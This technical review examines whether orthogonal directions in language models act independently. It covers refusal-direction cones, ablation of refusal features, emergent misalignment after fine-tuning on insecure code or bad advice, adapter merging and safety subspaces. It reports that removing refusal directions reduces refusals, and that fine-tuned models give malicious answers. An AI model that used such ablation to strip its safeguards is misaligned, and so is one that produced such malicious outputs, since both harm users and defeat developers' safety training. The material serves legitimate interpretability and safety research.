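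A difference in means always yields exactly one vector, so it can't show that there is only one. Wollschläger and colleagues instead used gradient descent to search for directions that strengthen refusal when added, weaken it when removed, and barely affect harmless answers when removed. They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with orthonormal basis vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ contains every combination

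$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

except the zero vector. The coefficients can't be negative because moving backwards along a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The evidence is weaker for the larger cones, because more of the sampled directions had little effect as the dimension grew. This happened at lower dimensions in the smaller Qwen models. Activation vectors have 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-weight Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-weight one, so larger models may have room for more refusal directions.

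The difference-in-means vector also seems to encode more than refusal. Removing it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 3.0 to 8.3 percentage points in all seven models tested. Removing the directions found by gradient descent lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.4 points.

### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

The basis vectors of a cone are orthogonal, but that doesn't show that they work independently. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues scaled the difference-in-means vector $v$ to length 1 and searched for another refusal direction $r$ with $r^\top v = 0$. Removing $v$ from an activation $x$ leaves $x - vv^\top x$, and

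$$r^\top(x - vv^\top x) = r^\top x - (r^\top v)(v^\top x) = r^\top x.$$

Removing $v$ therefore leaves the activations' component along $r$ unchanged at the layer of the removal. The researchers then tracked the cosine between $r$ and the activations at every layer on 128 harmful prompts, with and without $v$. Removing $v$ weakened $r$ in the later layers, and removing $r$ likewise weakened $v$.

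The identity holds at one layer, but the next layer computes its output from the whole vector. Suppose that the next layer adds

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(v^\top x + r^\top x - 1)$$

along $r$. If both readings are 1, the layer adds 1, and the reading along $r$ rises to 2. Without $v$, the layer adds nothing, and the reading along $r$ stays at 1. Removing $v$ has halved the signal along $r$ one layer later.

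Wollschläger and colleagues attribute the interaction to the network's nonlinear operations, but a linear layer can produce it too. A layer that adds $Mx$ to the activations carries a signal from $v$ to $r$ whenever $r^\top M v$ is not zero, and $r^\top M v$ can take any value even when $r^\top v = 0$.

The use of cosines doesn't explain the weakening. Removing $v$ shortens the activation vector $x$, which by itself slightly raises the cosine between $x$ and any direction orthogonal to $v$ with which $x$ already has a positive cosine. If the cosine between $v$ and $x$ is 0.3, the increase is about 5%, but the measured cosine fell.

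### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the ordinary activation at layer $l$, and let $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ be the activation when direction $\mu$ is missing from that layer and all earlier ones. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every layer in the set,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu).$$

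This definition does not include the angle between $\lambda$ and $\mu$. The only way to establish whether the condition holds is to run the network with and without each direction.

Adding a penalty for violations to the search produced several refusal directions that nearly met the condition, both with the difference-in-means vector and with one another. Each affected refusal much more than a random direction did, though the effect shrank as the number of directions grew. Either the extra constraints made the search harder, or these models have only a few such directions.

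In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together affected refusal more than removing one. Combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not increase the effect, so the independent directions probably capture different mechanisms. However, the search used the same target answers for every direction, which may have made them more alike than they needed to be.

Even representational independence is weaker than the behavioral independence defined in the introduction. All of these directions influence the same behavior, so changing one can change whether the model refuses even if it doesn't disturb the others. The penalty also applied only at the last token of harmful prompts, and only when a direction was removed. Two directions could pass this test and still interact on other prompts, or when fine-tuning strengthens one of them.

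### Different kinds of refusal

Safety training can also produce orthogonal safety directions. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests disguised in ways such as fiction or role-play. They fitted a linear map $x \mapsto Wx + b$ from the activations before training to those after it, then used a singular value decomposition of $W - I$ to split the shift into orthogonal directions, ranked by singular value.

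In the later layers, the largest direction predicted fairly accurately whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions responded to how requests were disguised. In layer 14, for example, one responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing prompts. Removing a third small direction mainly impaired refusals of one style of disguised request.

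Pan and colleagues then estimated how much each layer-14 direction contributed to the main refusal direction in layer 25. The estimates were 0.517 for harmful subject matter, −0.108 for fictional framing and 0.094 for mentions of ChatGPT. These directions are exactly orthogonal in layer 14, but all three contribute to the same refusal direction in layer 25, with fictional framing contributing negatively. We also learn little about the model from their orthogonality, because a singular value decomposition returns orthogonal directions for any matrix.

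Directions that are not orthogonal can have quite separate effects. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared two kinds of refusal in Gemma-2-9B: refusing harmful requests, and refusing to answer questions about the model itself, such as what its hidden instructions are. The directions that distinguish each kind of prompt from neutral questions had a cosine of 0.252, an angle of about 75°. This overlap is substantial, since two random directions in the model's 3,584-dimensional activations would typically have a cosine of about 0.017.

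The model originally refused every test prompt, both harmful requests and questions about itself. Switching off features aligned with the harm direction in a middle layer reduced refusals of harmful requests to 55%, while refusals of questions about the model stayed at 100%. Switching off features aligned with the self-reference direction reduced refusals of questions about the model to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests fell only to 95%. In a late layer, the effects were less separate, and switching off the harm features also made the model more compliant with questions about itself.

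Khindkar and Povarova could also change the style of a refusal without changing the decision. While the model answered questions about itself, they added the average difference between harmful and neutral activations, a vector with a cosine of 0.68 to their harm direction. The model generally kept refusing, but terms about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same length, the rate stayed between 1.1 and 2.2. In the reverse experiment, phrases such as "as an AI" rose only from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens. Cosine is symmetric, so no one could have predicted this asymmetry from the angle between the two vectors.

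The researchers used small samples, fitting each direction with ten prompts per category and testing removal on ten to twenty. The drop to 35% also overstates the change, because many of the formal refusals became polite deflections, and compliance ratings from a language model judge changed little.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice and questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to orthogonal. But strengthening almost any of the directions made the model refuse nearly everything, harmful or harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals. Joad and colleagues attribute this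 shared effect to a core of features that the different kinds of refusal have in common.

The similarity may partly reflect how strongly the models were steered. Most of the refusal rates were between 90% and 100%, where differences between directions are hard to see. The direction for incomplete questions in Qwen-7B was an exception, leaving refusal rates at about 50%, where they had started. Still, neither study supports using the angle between two refusal directions as a guide to how independently they work.

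### Why unrelated concepts can end up at right angles

There is some theoretical support for inferring orthogonality from independence, but not the reverse. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, unrelated concepts acquire orthogonal representations.

They describe text in terms of yes-or-no concepts, such as "royal" and "female". A context settles some of these concepts, and the next word settles the rest. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. The language model gives each context $d$ a vector $f(d)$ and each possible next word $c$ a vector $g(c)$, and the probability of the word is proportional to $\exp(f(d)^\top g(c))$. Let $c_1$ and $c_0$ be two words that differ only in concept $i$, such as "queen" and "king".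 Then

$$\big(g(c_1) - g(c_0)\big)^\top f(d) = \ln\frac{p(c_1\mid d)}{p(c_0\mid d)}.$$

Now change the context from $d$ to $d'$, which also reveals an unrelated concept $j$ with the value it has in both words. This doesn't affect the odds between $c_1$ and $c_0$, so the right-hand side stays the same. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\big(g(c_1) - g(c_0)\big)^\top \big(f(d') - f(d)\big) = 0.$$

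The direction for concept $i$ among words is therefore orthogonal to the direction for concept $j$ among contexts. If each concept has the same direction among words as among contexts, the two concepts' directions among words are orthogonal.

The proof assumes that training covers every combination of concepts and every context, that the model learns the relevant probabilities exactly, and that every combination of concepts has its own word. Jiang and colleagues point out that the last assumption can fail in real models, and that the directions for words and contexts may not match. Still, the directions for the 27 concepts they examined in Llama 2 were almost orthogonal to one another.

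These results don't let us infer independence from orthogonality. The theorem allows related concepts to be orthogonal too. In the simulations, representations with enough dimensions were nearly orthogonal whether or not the concepts were statistically related.

The algebra behind the proof suggests why. Suppose that concepts $i$ and $j$ are both present with probability 0.4, both absent with probability 0.4, and each present without the other with probability 0.1. Among words that have concept $j$, the odds of concept $i$ are 0.4 to 0.1, or 4 to 1. If the context shows that $j is present, the odds of $i$ are 0.8 to 0.2, which is also 4 to 1. The direction for $i$ among words is therefore orthogonal to the direction for $j$ among contexts, even though the two concepts are both present or both absent 80% of the time.

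The training objective doesn't determine these angles either. If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix $M$ and every context vector by the inverse transpose of $M$, all the products $f(d)^\top g(c)$ stay the same, and so do all the model's probabilities. But the angles can change. With

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

the orthogonal directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ become $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are 45° apart. Two models could therefore give the same probabilities for every prompt and disagree about which concepts are orthogonal. Jiang and colleagues attribute the near-orthogonality they observed partly to the way gradient descent chooses among equivalent solutions.

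The features that sparse autoencoders find overlap more than these word-level concepts. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) report that these features do not tend toward orthogonality without a penalty on overlap. They also prove, for a simplified model with a linear readout, that changing a feature's strength by $\delta$ adds an average error of at most $C\delta^2 S$, where $C$ is a constant and $S$ is a feature's total squared overlap with the others, averaged over all features. Low overlap therefore guarantees small side effects in that model, but since this is only an upper bound, the side effects may also be small when overlap is high.

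They used 65,536 features in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. By Shi and colleagues' lower bound, the average feature's squared overlaps with the others must add up to at least 27, compared with 1 for its overlap with itself. Each overlap can still be tiny, and only 20 features are active at a time.

Miller and colleagues tested whether the penalty helps by replacing the feature for one male first name with the feature for another while the model solved math word problems. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, and the model solved the problems about equally well. Less overlap made interventions more precise, but this was a lenient test of side effects because a person's name has no bearing on the arithmetic.

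### Fine-tuning one feature and changing its neighbors

Ordinary fine-tuning can change many features while barely changing the direction of the activations. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, refusals or tool use. At the three layers tested, the average cosine similarity between activations before and after training was at least 0.96. But when Chopra split the same activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, the cosine similarity between feature strengths before and after training was as low as 0.557. Some of the changed features had no apparent connection to the task.

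These figures are compatible because a vector at a cosine of 0.96 to its original direction still has a perpendicular component 28% as long as the vector, which is enough to switch many weak features on or off. But the autoencoder learned its features from the original model, so some of the difference may come from a poor fit to the new activations.

A more troubling kind of spillover is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it when models they had trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to general questions. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this happens because features for insecure code overlap with those for toxic content.

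Their derivation starts by writing an activation as a sum of feature directions, $h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. Suppose that training on insecure code moves the activation by an amount $\alpha$ along the corresponding direction, so that $\Delta h \approx \alpha\, d_{\text{insecure}}$. The reading of any other feature $j$ then changes by

$$\Delta f_j = \langle d_j, \Delta h\rangle \approx \alpha\,\langle d_j, d_{\text{insecure}}\rangle.$$

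If the directions have length 1, the last factor is their cosine, as in the pentagon, so an orthogonal feature would gain nothing.

The derivation assumes that fine-tuning pushes activations along one feature at a time and that no threshold filters out small changes. It also covers only one layer, and the refusal experiments show that later layers can link directions that are orthogonal in an earlier layer.

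To test the idea, Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned five models on secure or insecure code. They asked each model eight general questions repeatedly and used a version of GPT-4o to count coherent but misaligned answers. They also selected the 100 autoencoder features that best identified secure code, and did the same for insecure code and toxic text. They measured how similar each code group was to the toxic group by averaging each code feature's highest cosine similarity with any toxic feature.

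| Model | Similarity to toxic features, secure code | Misaligned answers, secure code | Similarity to toxic features, insecure code | Misaligned answers, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 56 | 0.209 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 16 | 0.173 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0 | 0.139 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 11 | 0.303 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 11 | 0.168 | 81 |

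None of the models gave misaligned answers before fine-tuning. The similarities for secure code are mostly close to what chance would produce. In Gemma 2 2B, a random direction's highest cosine with 100 other random directions would be about 0.05. Features for insecure code were clearly closer to toxic features than chance would produce.

Incorrect advice gave a similar result. In Gemma 2 2B, features for bad health, career and legal advice had similarities of 0.254 to 0.280, and training on such advice produced 297 to 419 misaligned answers. Features for correct advice had similarities of about 0.05, and training on it produced 30 to 41 misaligned answers.

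Similarity does not predict the amount of misalignment well, though. Llama had by far the highest similarity but only 35 misaligned answers, and the rank correlation across the five models is 0.3. The effect of secure code is even harder to explain by similarity. Secure code made Gemma 2 2B give 56 misaligned answers, more than half as many as insecure code did, although its features were no closer to toxic ones than random directions would be.

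Minegishi and colleagues also used the geometry to filter training data. Gemma 2 2B gave 87 misaligned answers after training on a mixture of secure and insecure code. Removing the half of the examples closest to toxic features reduced this to 57, compared with 84 after removing a random half and 59 after filtering with a language model as judge. The filter may have worked by removing insecure code, since training on secure code alone produced 56. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that a causal test would change the distance between features and see whether misalignment follows.

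### Rival explanations of emergent misalignment

Other researchers think that the harmful behaviors share one feature instead of having separate features that overlap. One proposal is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious "persona" that the model can already represent. Another is that models trained on different kinds of bad data acquire nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosines mostly above 0.8. A third is that models learn to be harmful in general more easily than they learn to be harmful on only one topic. Orthogonal methods might prevent the spillover by separating two overlapping features, but they can't do this if one feature drives both behaviors.

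Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute both the persona account and the idea of a common direction. They argue that misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. Using the original model's activations, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the center of the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the center drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models. These correlations are somewhat inflated because they use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best-performing layer, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

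Their strongest evidence against a common direction comes from Olmo-3.1-32B. The misalignment directions from training on bad medical advice and on insecure code were almost orthogonal, with an average cosine of −0.04. After training on bad medical advice, the model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.28%. This is another case in which changing an almost orthogonal direction had a large effect on behavior.

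The case against personas is less convincing because it relies on an average across four models that behaved very differently. Li and colleagues found that harmfulness depended strongly on distance after fine-tuning but not, on average, when they only instructed the original model to act evil. In Olmo, however, the correlation was about as strong with the evil instruction (−0.66) as after fine-tuning (−0.65).

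Distance between prompts and overlap between features may describe two parts of the same process. As before, one gradient step on an example with layer input $h$ and error signal $\delta$ changes the layer's weights by $-\eta\,\delta h^\top$. On another prompt with input $h'$, the layer's output therefore changes by

$$-\eta\,(h^\top h')\,\delta.$$

Minegishi and colleagues' account concerns the vector $\delta$, which determines which features change. Li and colleagues measured something closer to $h^\top h'$, the number that determines how strongly the change affects a given prompt. An update whose $\delta$ is orthogonal to the toxic features could still affect other behaviors on every prompt that resembles the training data.

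In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that similar prompts play a role and that learning only the narrow task is difficult. Activations from before fine-tuning predicted how aligned a model's answers would be afterwards. The shifts that fine-tuning caused on training and test prompts occupied overlapping subspaces, consistent with the overlap between harmful and harmless prompts in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well but did less damage outside the narrow task, and found no strong example.

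## What happens when adapters are made orthogonal to each other

Adapters for everyday skills allow a more direct test of sense (a) than refusal directions do. A developer can train two adapters separately, add both to one model, and measure how well the combined model retains each skill.

### Task arithmetic and adapter merging

Task arithmetic treats a whole fine-tuning update as something to add or subtract. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\tau_t$ is the update from training on task $t$, the merged model is

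$$\theta_0 + \sum_t \alpha_t \tau_t,$$

where the developer chooses the coefficients $\alpha_t$. A negative coefficient is meant to make the model forget a task. Merging LoRA adapters usually means the same thing, with each $\tau_t$ built from products $B_tA_t$. The best coefficients are typically below 1, which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues explain by the lower interference close to the original weights.

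People expect orthogonal updates to combine without interference because updates that point the same way overshoot when added, while opposite ones cancel. Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced task arithmetic, observed less interference between updates with low cosine similarity. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that increased the cosine between updates while holding each task's own performance fixed, after which the merged model collapsed. A large cosine therefore seems harmful, but a cosine of zero may not be enough to prevent interference.

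Consider two updates to a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

$$\Delta W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their inner product is $1 - 1 = 0$, but the updates still interfere. On the input $(1, 0)$ both add $(1, 0)$, so merging them doubles the change, and on $(0, 1)$ they cancel completely. The inner product is zero because these two effects offset each other. The same paper cites evidence that in real models, updates with a small overall cosine can still overlap substantially in their strongest singular directions.

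*Model Merging* (2026) defines a stricter measure that would catch this case. It places the output-side singular vectors of all the updates in a matrix $U$, the input-side ones in $V$, and the singular values in a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$. The measure is then the sum of the absolute entries of

$$(U^\top U - I)\,\Sigma\,(V^\top V - I).$$

This measure is 4 for the two updates above but zero for the earlier two-by-two counterexample to O-LoRA, because the output directions there are orthogonal, which makes the first factor zero. Like the cosine, it is computed from the updates alone, without the inputs they will receive.

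### Frozen random factors

*LoRI* provides the main evidence in favor of orthogonal adapters. It gives each adapter a different random input-side factor, freezes it, and trains only the output-side factor, so the trained adapters are nearly orthogonal. A sparse version trains only the 10% of output-side entries that matter most for the task.

The experiments merged four adapters for Llama-3-8B. The table shows average accuracy on eight language-understanding tests, accuracy on GSM8K, the share of programming problems solved within ten attempts, and the share of harmful requests refused, all in percent.

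| Adapters | Language | Math | Code | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, separate | 87.1 | 64.4 | 50.8 | 91.6 |
| LoRA, merged | 85.0 | 57.8 | 22.3 | 84.4 |
| LoRI, separate | 87.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 92.8 |
| LoRI, merged | 83.2 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 86.6 |
| Sparse LoRI, separate | 86.8 | 62.7 | 59.6 | 93.8 |
| Sparse LoRI, merged | 81.2 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 84.7 |

Merging reduced ordinary LoRA's programming score by more than half but reduced LoRI's by only one point. On the other tasks, the two methods lost similar amounts, and LoRI lost slightly more than LoRA on language and math. The sparse adapters have the same kind of frozen random factors but lost 17.5 points on math. With Mistral-7B as the base model, LoRA's programming score fell by only 1.2 points, which left little room for LoRI to improve on it. LoRI did retain refusals better on that model, losing 10.9 points compared with 16.3 for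 LoRA.

If near-orthogonality were the main cause, we would expect a more even benefit. LoRI also trains only about half as many weights as LoRA, and its code adapter was already much better than LoRA's before merging. Either difference could affect how well the adapters combine.

A frozen random factor also doesn't filter inputs by task. At rank 32, a random projection keeps about 9% of the length of any vector with 4,096 entries, whichever task it comes from, so a math prompt enters the code adapter about as strongly as a programming prompt does. Freezing the factors brings the adapters close to satisfying (a) but doesn't in itself help satisfy (c).

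*LoRI* also tested training in sequence, first on safety data and then on another task. The sparse version preserved refusals best, though it generally learned the new tasks less well than the dense version. In this test, both stages used the same frozen factor, so any separation between them had to come from the sparse masks. Masks for different tasks overlapped in about 1% of entries, as two random 10% selections would. Changing few entries may have preserved refusals simply by limiting the update.

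### Strict orthogonality at merge time

Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of orthogonality more carefully in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality*. Their method, Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout, randomly lets at most one adapter contribute to each coordinate of a layer's output. With two adapters at equal shares, each contributes to half the coordinates, and the method doubles those contributions to preserve their expected size. The two adapters never contribute to the same coordinate, so the inner product of their contributions is exactly zero for every input.

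They compared this method with adding the adapters directly and with ordinary random dropout. Ordinary dropout also keeps half of each adapter's coordinates, but it chooses them independently for each adapter, so the two adapters overlap on about a quarter of the coordinates. This control separates the effect of orthogonality from the effect of discarding half of each adapter.

The researchers trained one adapter for the image generator SDXL on each of 30 subjects from the DreamBooth dataset. They merged all 435 pairs and generated four images per pair with each method, starting from the same random noise. Five people judged which of two images better represented both subjects, and the majority decided each case.

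Raters preferred direct addition to orthogonal merging in 81.3% of cases and to ordinary dropout in 84.0%. They preferred orthogonal merging to ordinary dropout in only 52.7%. That small advantage may reflect image quality, since the orthogonal images also scored slightly higher on all five automatic quality measures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strict orthogonality did not observably make the images more faithful to their subjects. They also merged characters and styles using adapters from public websites, but show only example images of the results.

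The adapters were highly redundant, which may explain the result. The subject or style remained recognizable even with 90% of an adapter's output coordinates dropped. If a random half of the coordinates carries the whole concept, both concepts survive masking, and the next layer can mix them as before. As in the counterexample to O-LoRA, the adapters write to different parts of the output but respond to the same input.

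This experiment measures whether two subjects combine well in one picture. Behavioral independence is slightly different, because it would require that adding the second adapter not change pictures that show only the first subject. The higher quality of images made by direct merging suggests that some interaction between adapters is useful. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) similarly cites a merging method that lets tasks share a subspace and can outperform strict orthogonalization.

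### Nearly orthogonal adapters with similar effects

Adapters trained without any special method are often nearly orthogonal to each other. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-8 adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across the 11,175 pairs, the mean cosine between updates, averaged over layers, was 0.0066, an angle of about 89.6°. Every pair had a cosine between 0.004 and 0.013.

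They also worked out what cosine to expect if two adapters received identical training signals. Suppose that both receive the same gradient $G$ for the full weight matrix but start from different random input-side factors $A_1$ and $A_2$. LoRA starts $B$ at zero, so plain gradient steps make $B_i$ proportional to $GA_i^\top$ as long as $A_i$ barely changes. The update is then proportional to

$$G A_i^\top A_i \approx G P_i,$$

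up to a constant factor, where $P_i$ projects onto a random subspace of $r$ dimensions in an input space of $d_{\text{in}}$ dimensions. Each projection keeps a fraction $r/d_{\text{in}}$ of the squared length of $G$, while the inner product of the two updates is only about $(r/d_{\text{in}})^2$ times that squared length. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\cos(\Delta W_1, \Delta W_2) \approx \frac{r}{d_{\text{in}}}.$$

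For rank 8 and 4,096 inputs, this is about 0.002. Two adapters can therefore look almost orthogonal even if they learned from identical gradients.

Their effects on the training input can nevertheless point in exactly the same direction. Suppose that the gradient comes from a single example with layer input $h$ and error signal $\delta$, so that $G = \delta h^\top$. After one step, adapter $i$ changes the layer's output on $h$ by

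$$-\eta\,\lVert A_i h\rVert^2\,\delta.$$

Both changes lie along $\delta$, and merging the adapters adds them. The adapters' weight updates are almost orthogonal only because the two random factors pick up different parts of the same input.

The document adapters' mean cosine was nearly four times the average reference value of 0.0018. Pulici and colleagues infer that training moved the input-side factors toward shared directions. The output-side subspaces also overlapped about three times as much as random ones would.

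The adapters also had a lot in common behaviorally. When the model could read an article while answering questions about it, an adapter trained on a different article gave 82% of the improvement that the article's own adapter gave. On fill-in-the-blank questions without the article, it gave only 2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Evidently, the adapters had all learned to extract answers from a supplied text, and each had also learned some facts specific to its own article.

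Merging preserved the common skill much better than the facts. Merges of 16 or more adapters kept 87–89% of the improvement on questions with the article present but only 12–16% of the improvement without it. A single adapter trained on all the articles kept 94% of the improvement without the article. Dilution may account for some of the loss, since merging 16 adapters leaves each at a sixteenth of its original strength. But if the adapters did not interfere at all, a developer could avoid dilution by adding them at full strength.

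The angles between adapters partly reflected the articles' subject areas. About 71% of an adapter's nearest neighbors in weight space came from the same subject area, compared with 16% expected by chance. But in a test with 30 articles, choosing the nearest other adapter gave no detectably better answers than choosing one at random. The test was too small to rule out a useful advantage.

Low cosines between adapters with similar purposes also occur outside this experiment. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) compares updates from training on the same task in different languages. The researchers expected the updates to be similar but found fairly low cosines, even between English and German.

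### A proof about specialized features

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to link orthogonality with weight disentanglement. They start from task-feature specialization, which means that different tasks use disjoint sets of internal features. Each column $w_k$ of a weight matrix produces one feature, and a task uses the features that its outputs are sensitive to.

To see why this prevents interference, take an old input $x$ and an update $\tau_{\text{new}}$ from training on another task. If the model is linear around its starting weights, column $k$ contributes

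$$\langle (\tau_{\text{new}})_k,\; \nabla_{w_k} f(x;\theta_0)\rangle$$

to the change in the old output. If the new task uses feature $k$, the old task doesn't, so the gradient is zero. If the new task doesn't use the feature, training leaves its column alone, so the update is zero. Every term vanishes, which gives (b) and therefore disentanglement.

Specialization also makes the columns for different tasks orthogonal in the original weight matrix if the layer's inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so orthogonality and disentanglement are both consequences of specialization. Liu and colleagues write that orthogonality "should not be seen as a direct cause of disentanglement", but they argue that disentanglement is more likely when orthogonality is observed.

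Orthogonality is weaker evidence of specialization if it often occurs without specialization. Suppose 10% of models have specialized features, and 90% have nearly orthogonal columns, including all the specialized ones. Observing orthogonality then raises the probability of specialization only from 10% to 11%. Liu and colleagues found angles sharply concentrated around 90° in a version of CLIP, but random columns with 768 entries would also typically be within about two degrees of a right angle.

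Their training method, OrthoReg, tries to produce disentanglement by imposing orthogonality. It adds the penalty

$$\lVert \Delta W^\top \Delta W - I\rVert_F^2,$$

which pushes the columns within one task's update to be orthogonal and have length 1. The penalty doesn't compare updates from different tasks. To connect the two, a second proof assumes that the updates behave like independent random draws from matrices with orthonormal columns, which makes them nearly orthogonal to one another.

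The second proof also keeps the linear approximation and assumes that the output gradient on a typical old input points in nearly the same direction as the old task's update. This last assumption is what lets it move from (a) to (b). Liu and colleagues' own analysis of linearized fine-tuning shows how much depends on it. In that setting, the old update is a weighted sum of the old examples' output gradients $J(x_i)$, here written as vectors with weights $a_i$, so

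$$\langle \tau_{\text{old}}, \tau_{\text{new}}\rangle = \sum_i a_i\,\langle J(x_i), \tau_{\text{new}}\rangle.$$

Each inner product on the right is the change the new update makes to one old output. Orthogonality requires only that their weighted sum be zero, while disentanglement requires each to be zero.

Suppose two old examples have output gradients $(1, 0.3)$ and $(1, -0.3)$, and the old update is their sum, $(2, 0)$. Each gradient has a cosine of 0.96 with the old update, so the alignment assumption looks reasonable. The new update $(0, 1)$ is exactly orthogonal to the old one, but it raises one output by 0.3 and lowers the other by 0.3. If the outputs were refusal scores for two harmful requests, the model could become more likely to comply with one of them.

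OrthoReg improved merging. Liu and colleagues combined updates for eight image-classification tasks in three sizes of CLIP. Adding OrthoReg to ordinary full fine-tuning raised average accuracy after merging from 70.3% to 73.4% in the smallest model and from 84.1% to 88.2% in the largest. It also made subtraction more selective. In the smallest model, subtracting a task's update reduced average accuracy on that task to 18.6% with OrthoReg and 25.1% without it, while the model kept at least 95% of its original accuracy on ImageNet.

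They also report accuracy relative to separate models for each task, which in the largest model rose from 89% to 100%. Judging by the two sets of figures, the separate models' own accuracy fell from about 94% to 88% in the largest model and from about 91% to 78% in the smallest. Part of the relative improvement therefore comes from weaker separate models, and the 100% isn't clear evidence that the penalty removed all interference. The penalty also controls the updates' size, so the gains in merged accuracy can't be attributed to angles alone. When the researchers applied the penalty only to LoRA adapters in the feed-forward layers, accuracy changed by less than one point and fell slightly in the smallest model.

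### Interference depends on the prompt

A more direct approach is to make each adapter respond weakly to the other tasks' inputs. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, collect the activations $H_1$ that another task sends into a layer, one per row, and look for an input-side factor $A_2$ that minimizes

$$\lVert A_2 H_1^\top\rVert_F \quad\text{subject to}\quad A_2A_2^\top = I.$$

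The solution uses the directions in which those activations vary least. This approximates (c), since real activations rarely allow an exact zero.

The solution served as the starting point for training, since freezing $A_2$ there hurt performance on the new task. With eight language tasks in RoBERTa-large, average performance after ordinary merging rose from 70.0% to 76.6%, and the separate adapters performed about as well as before. The improvement was smaller in T5-large, from 53.0% to 55.8%, and performance on one task fell from 44.9% to 28.9%. Choosing adapters according to the other tasks' inputs seems to help on average, but it can still seriously damage one behavior.

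The same updates can also interfere to different degrees on different prompts. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, predicted a merged model's next-word scores by adding the changes each update makes on its own. They then divided the gap between the predicted and actual probabilities by how far the merged model's probabilities had moved from the original model's.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Zhu and colleagues compared merging code and safety updates with merging code and math updates, after scaling the updates to equal length. The code–safety pair interacted more strongly by 6.0 percentage points on code prompts and 7.6 points on general instructions, but by only 0.1 points on math prompts. The angle between two updates is a single number, so it can't capture how their interaction varies across prompts. Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier work that found simple angles between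 adapters to be an unstable predictor of interference. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) cites evidence that incompatible representations predict failed merges better than conflicts between weights do.

The wording around a prompt also mattered. On a set of public programming problems, the difference between the two pairs was 6.9 points. It fell to 0.3 when the same problems used the instruction template from training, but rose to 12.5 in a chat template not used in training. A companion study attributes the fall to the measure's denominator and reports that the underlying interaction was still present. A developer who tests a merged model only in its training format could therefore miss interference that appears when users phrase their requests differently.

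## Whether safety occupies its own subspace of the weights

A fine-tuning update can avoid changing safety behavior only if safety training occupies some part of the weights that the new skill doesn't need. Defenses that project updates away from a "safety subspace" depend on such a part existing and on developers being able to find it. Several groups report finding such a subspace, but a study of five open models concludes that safety and general learning use the same directions.

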